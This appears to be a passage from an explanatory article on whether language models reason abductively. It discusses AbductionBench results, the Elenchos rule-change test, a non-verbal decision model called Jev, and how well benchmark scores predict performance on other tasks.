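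GPT-5.6-Luna correctly solved the puzzle about the stolen base in two separate attempts, but its reasoning followed a different order in each. In one, it named Mary in the first step and then defended the choice, while in the other it went through the evidence before naming her. Someone who valued only open-minded reasoning would prefer the second attempt.

Contradictions are a more useful warning sign. Across all eight models, chains that ended in wrong answers made more claims in their earliest steps that the model later contradicted without resolving the conflict. Hedging and changes of direction mid-chain were also more common in chains with wrong answers, so they usually didn't signal a successful correction. GPT-5.6-Luna explicitly corrected itself in only one of 684 chains.

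### When evidence arrives in stages

A model can also get the right answer early and ignore the evidence that follows. In AbductionBench's cyberattack cases, where the evidence arrives over several turns, models never changed their first answer in 78.5% of the 400 episodes.

In 72 of the 79 episodes where the final answer was right, the model had already named the right group in the first turn, usually after seeing only four pieces of evidence. Accuracy rose during the episodes from 40% to 44% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 24% to 30% for GPT-5.6-Luna. The other six models finished with the same accuracy they started with. Frequently changing answers didn't help. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and was never right.

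These results suggest that models hold on to their first explanation, but the experiment's design may have encouraged this. Seeing their earlier answers may have led the models to repeat them, and Salimi and colleagues had turned off the models' built-in reasoning where possible. A useful control would give the models all the evidence at once. If they then did much better, early commitment would be the problem, but if they did no better, they probably don't know enough about the groups.

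In AbductionBench's interactive tasks, models diagnose patients or computer faults by asking for information. Episodes that began with a relevant request ended with the right answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest. But the judge rated relevance against the right answer, so this measure also depends on the answer key. Relevant first requests may also go with right answers because a model that understands a case will tend both to ask better questions and to diagnose it correctly.

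### Choosing without writing

Jev, which its maker, TypeSafe AI, calls a "System One" decision model, scored 88.0% on e-CARE and 86.7% on ART without writing any reasoning.

Jev averaged 62.0% over six single-choice tasks. The small language models averaged between 48.3% and 59.3% when they answered directly, and the large ones between 64.7% and 74.5%. Jev does worst on long cases. It fell far behind on detective puzzles, and it scored 50.7% on DiagnosisArena, a set of medical cases, where the best language model scored 74.7%.

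Jev's score of 86.7% on ART doesn't rule out reasoning inside it, and TypeSafe AI hasn't published Jev's design. People also make such judgments without working through an argument, as when a walker sees footprints and concludes that somebody has passed. Jev may do something similar, or it may have learned which words go together, and the score is consistent with both.

### Seeing the smoke but not the fire

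*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that language models' answers resemble abduction because the models were trained on human explanations. On this view, people infer a fire from smoke because they know that fires cause smoke, whereas a model produces the word "fire" because "fire" and "smoke" often appear together as cause and effect in its training text.

But the way a model learned a connection doesn't determine how it can use it. Text that mentions causes and effects together contains information about what causes what, and people also learn much of what they know from other people's explanations. The paper's argument can be tested through its prediction that models may fail on puzzles with an unfamiliar twist, which people can adapt to.

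Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann built such a test, called Elenchos, in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (2026). A program takes a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a tiny language in which all computation consists of applying functions), and may secretly change some of its rules. The model can probe the resulting system and must decide whether anything has changed and, if so, which rule changes would explain the system's behavior.

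In an invented example, the function "x x" writes its input twice. Given "a", it should return "a a", because the rules replace every x with "a". Suppose the altered system returns "a x" instead. The error may arise because the system now replaces only the first x, or because it never replaces the last symbol. Applying the function "x x x" to "a" would help distinguish these explanations, since the system would return "a x x" under the first and "a a x" under the second.

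Steiglechner and colleagues found that models often detected that a system had changed but had difficulty identifying the changes responsible. The models did substantially worse when several changes interacted, and frequently found only some of them. More reasoning improved their results only modestly, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

If Elenchos asked only whether the system had changed, a model could often be right without having an explanation. Part of the gap may come from guessing, since a yes-or-no answer is much easier to guess than a particular set of changes. Elenchos differs from everyday abduction because common sense doesn't help a model work out an altered rule. But this makes it harder for a model to succeed by association, as it might when inferring fire from smoke.

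The blog post *Is it reasoning or just a fixed bias* describes another test with unfamiliar content. Its questions use made-up concepts and have several technically correct answers, one of which is best. For most models, the accuracies on one-step and two-step questions added up to about 100%. The author concludes that the models have a fixed tendency to generalize by a certain amount, regardless of the question's logic.

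Suppose a test has two kinds of question, and the more general answer is best for one kind and wrong for the other. A model that chose the more general answer 90% of the time, regardless of the kind of question, would score 90% on the first kind and 10% on the second. If four fifths of the questions were of the first kind, it would score 74% overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1).

### Can a score be useful anyway?

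One could argue that a model's reasoning doesn't matter much if its answers are right. We can't observe people's reasoning directly either, and a hospital might reasonably prefer the doctor who makes more correct diagnoses, even if neither doctor can explain how they reach their diagnoses.

This is most convincing when someone can check each answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science of AI reasoning "far from settled", but notes that an OpenAI model solved a famous open mathematical problem in May 2026. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. Jenny often can't check who made the mess, so she has to rely on how well the model did on other questions.

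The reply therefore depends on whether a score predicts performance elsewhere. AbductionBench allows a rough test, because the same eight models took ART and two interactive tests of medical diagnosis. A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the models, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Using the models' direct answers on ART, the correlations are:

- ART and VivaBench, in which models question a simulated examiner about a patient: 0.90.
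- ART and the single-choice version of DDXPlus, in which models question a patient and pick a disease: −0.19.

Models' scores on ART predict their ranking on VivaBench very well but don't predict their ranking on DDXPlus at all. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest on ART, at 94.0%, but only 22% on DDXPlus, while Gemma-4-E2B scored 70.0% on ART and 44% on DDXPlus. With eight models and 50 cases per test, both correlations are imprecise. The high correlation between ART and VivaBench may also mostly reflect model size, since larger models do better on most tests.

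Scores are more useful for predicting performance on similar questions, but even small changes to the questions can affect the results, as they did when BERT was tested on reworded QuAIL questions. A developer who only wants a model to choose between two short explanations could reasonably rely on its ART score. To find out whether the model can diagnose patients or revise a theory as evidence comes in, the developer would have to test it on those tasks.
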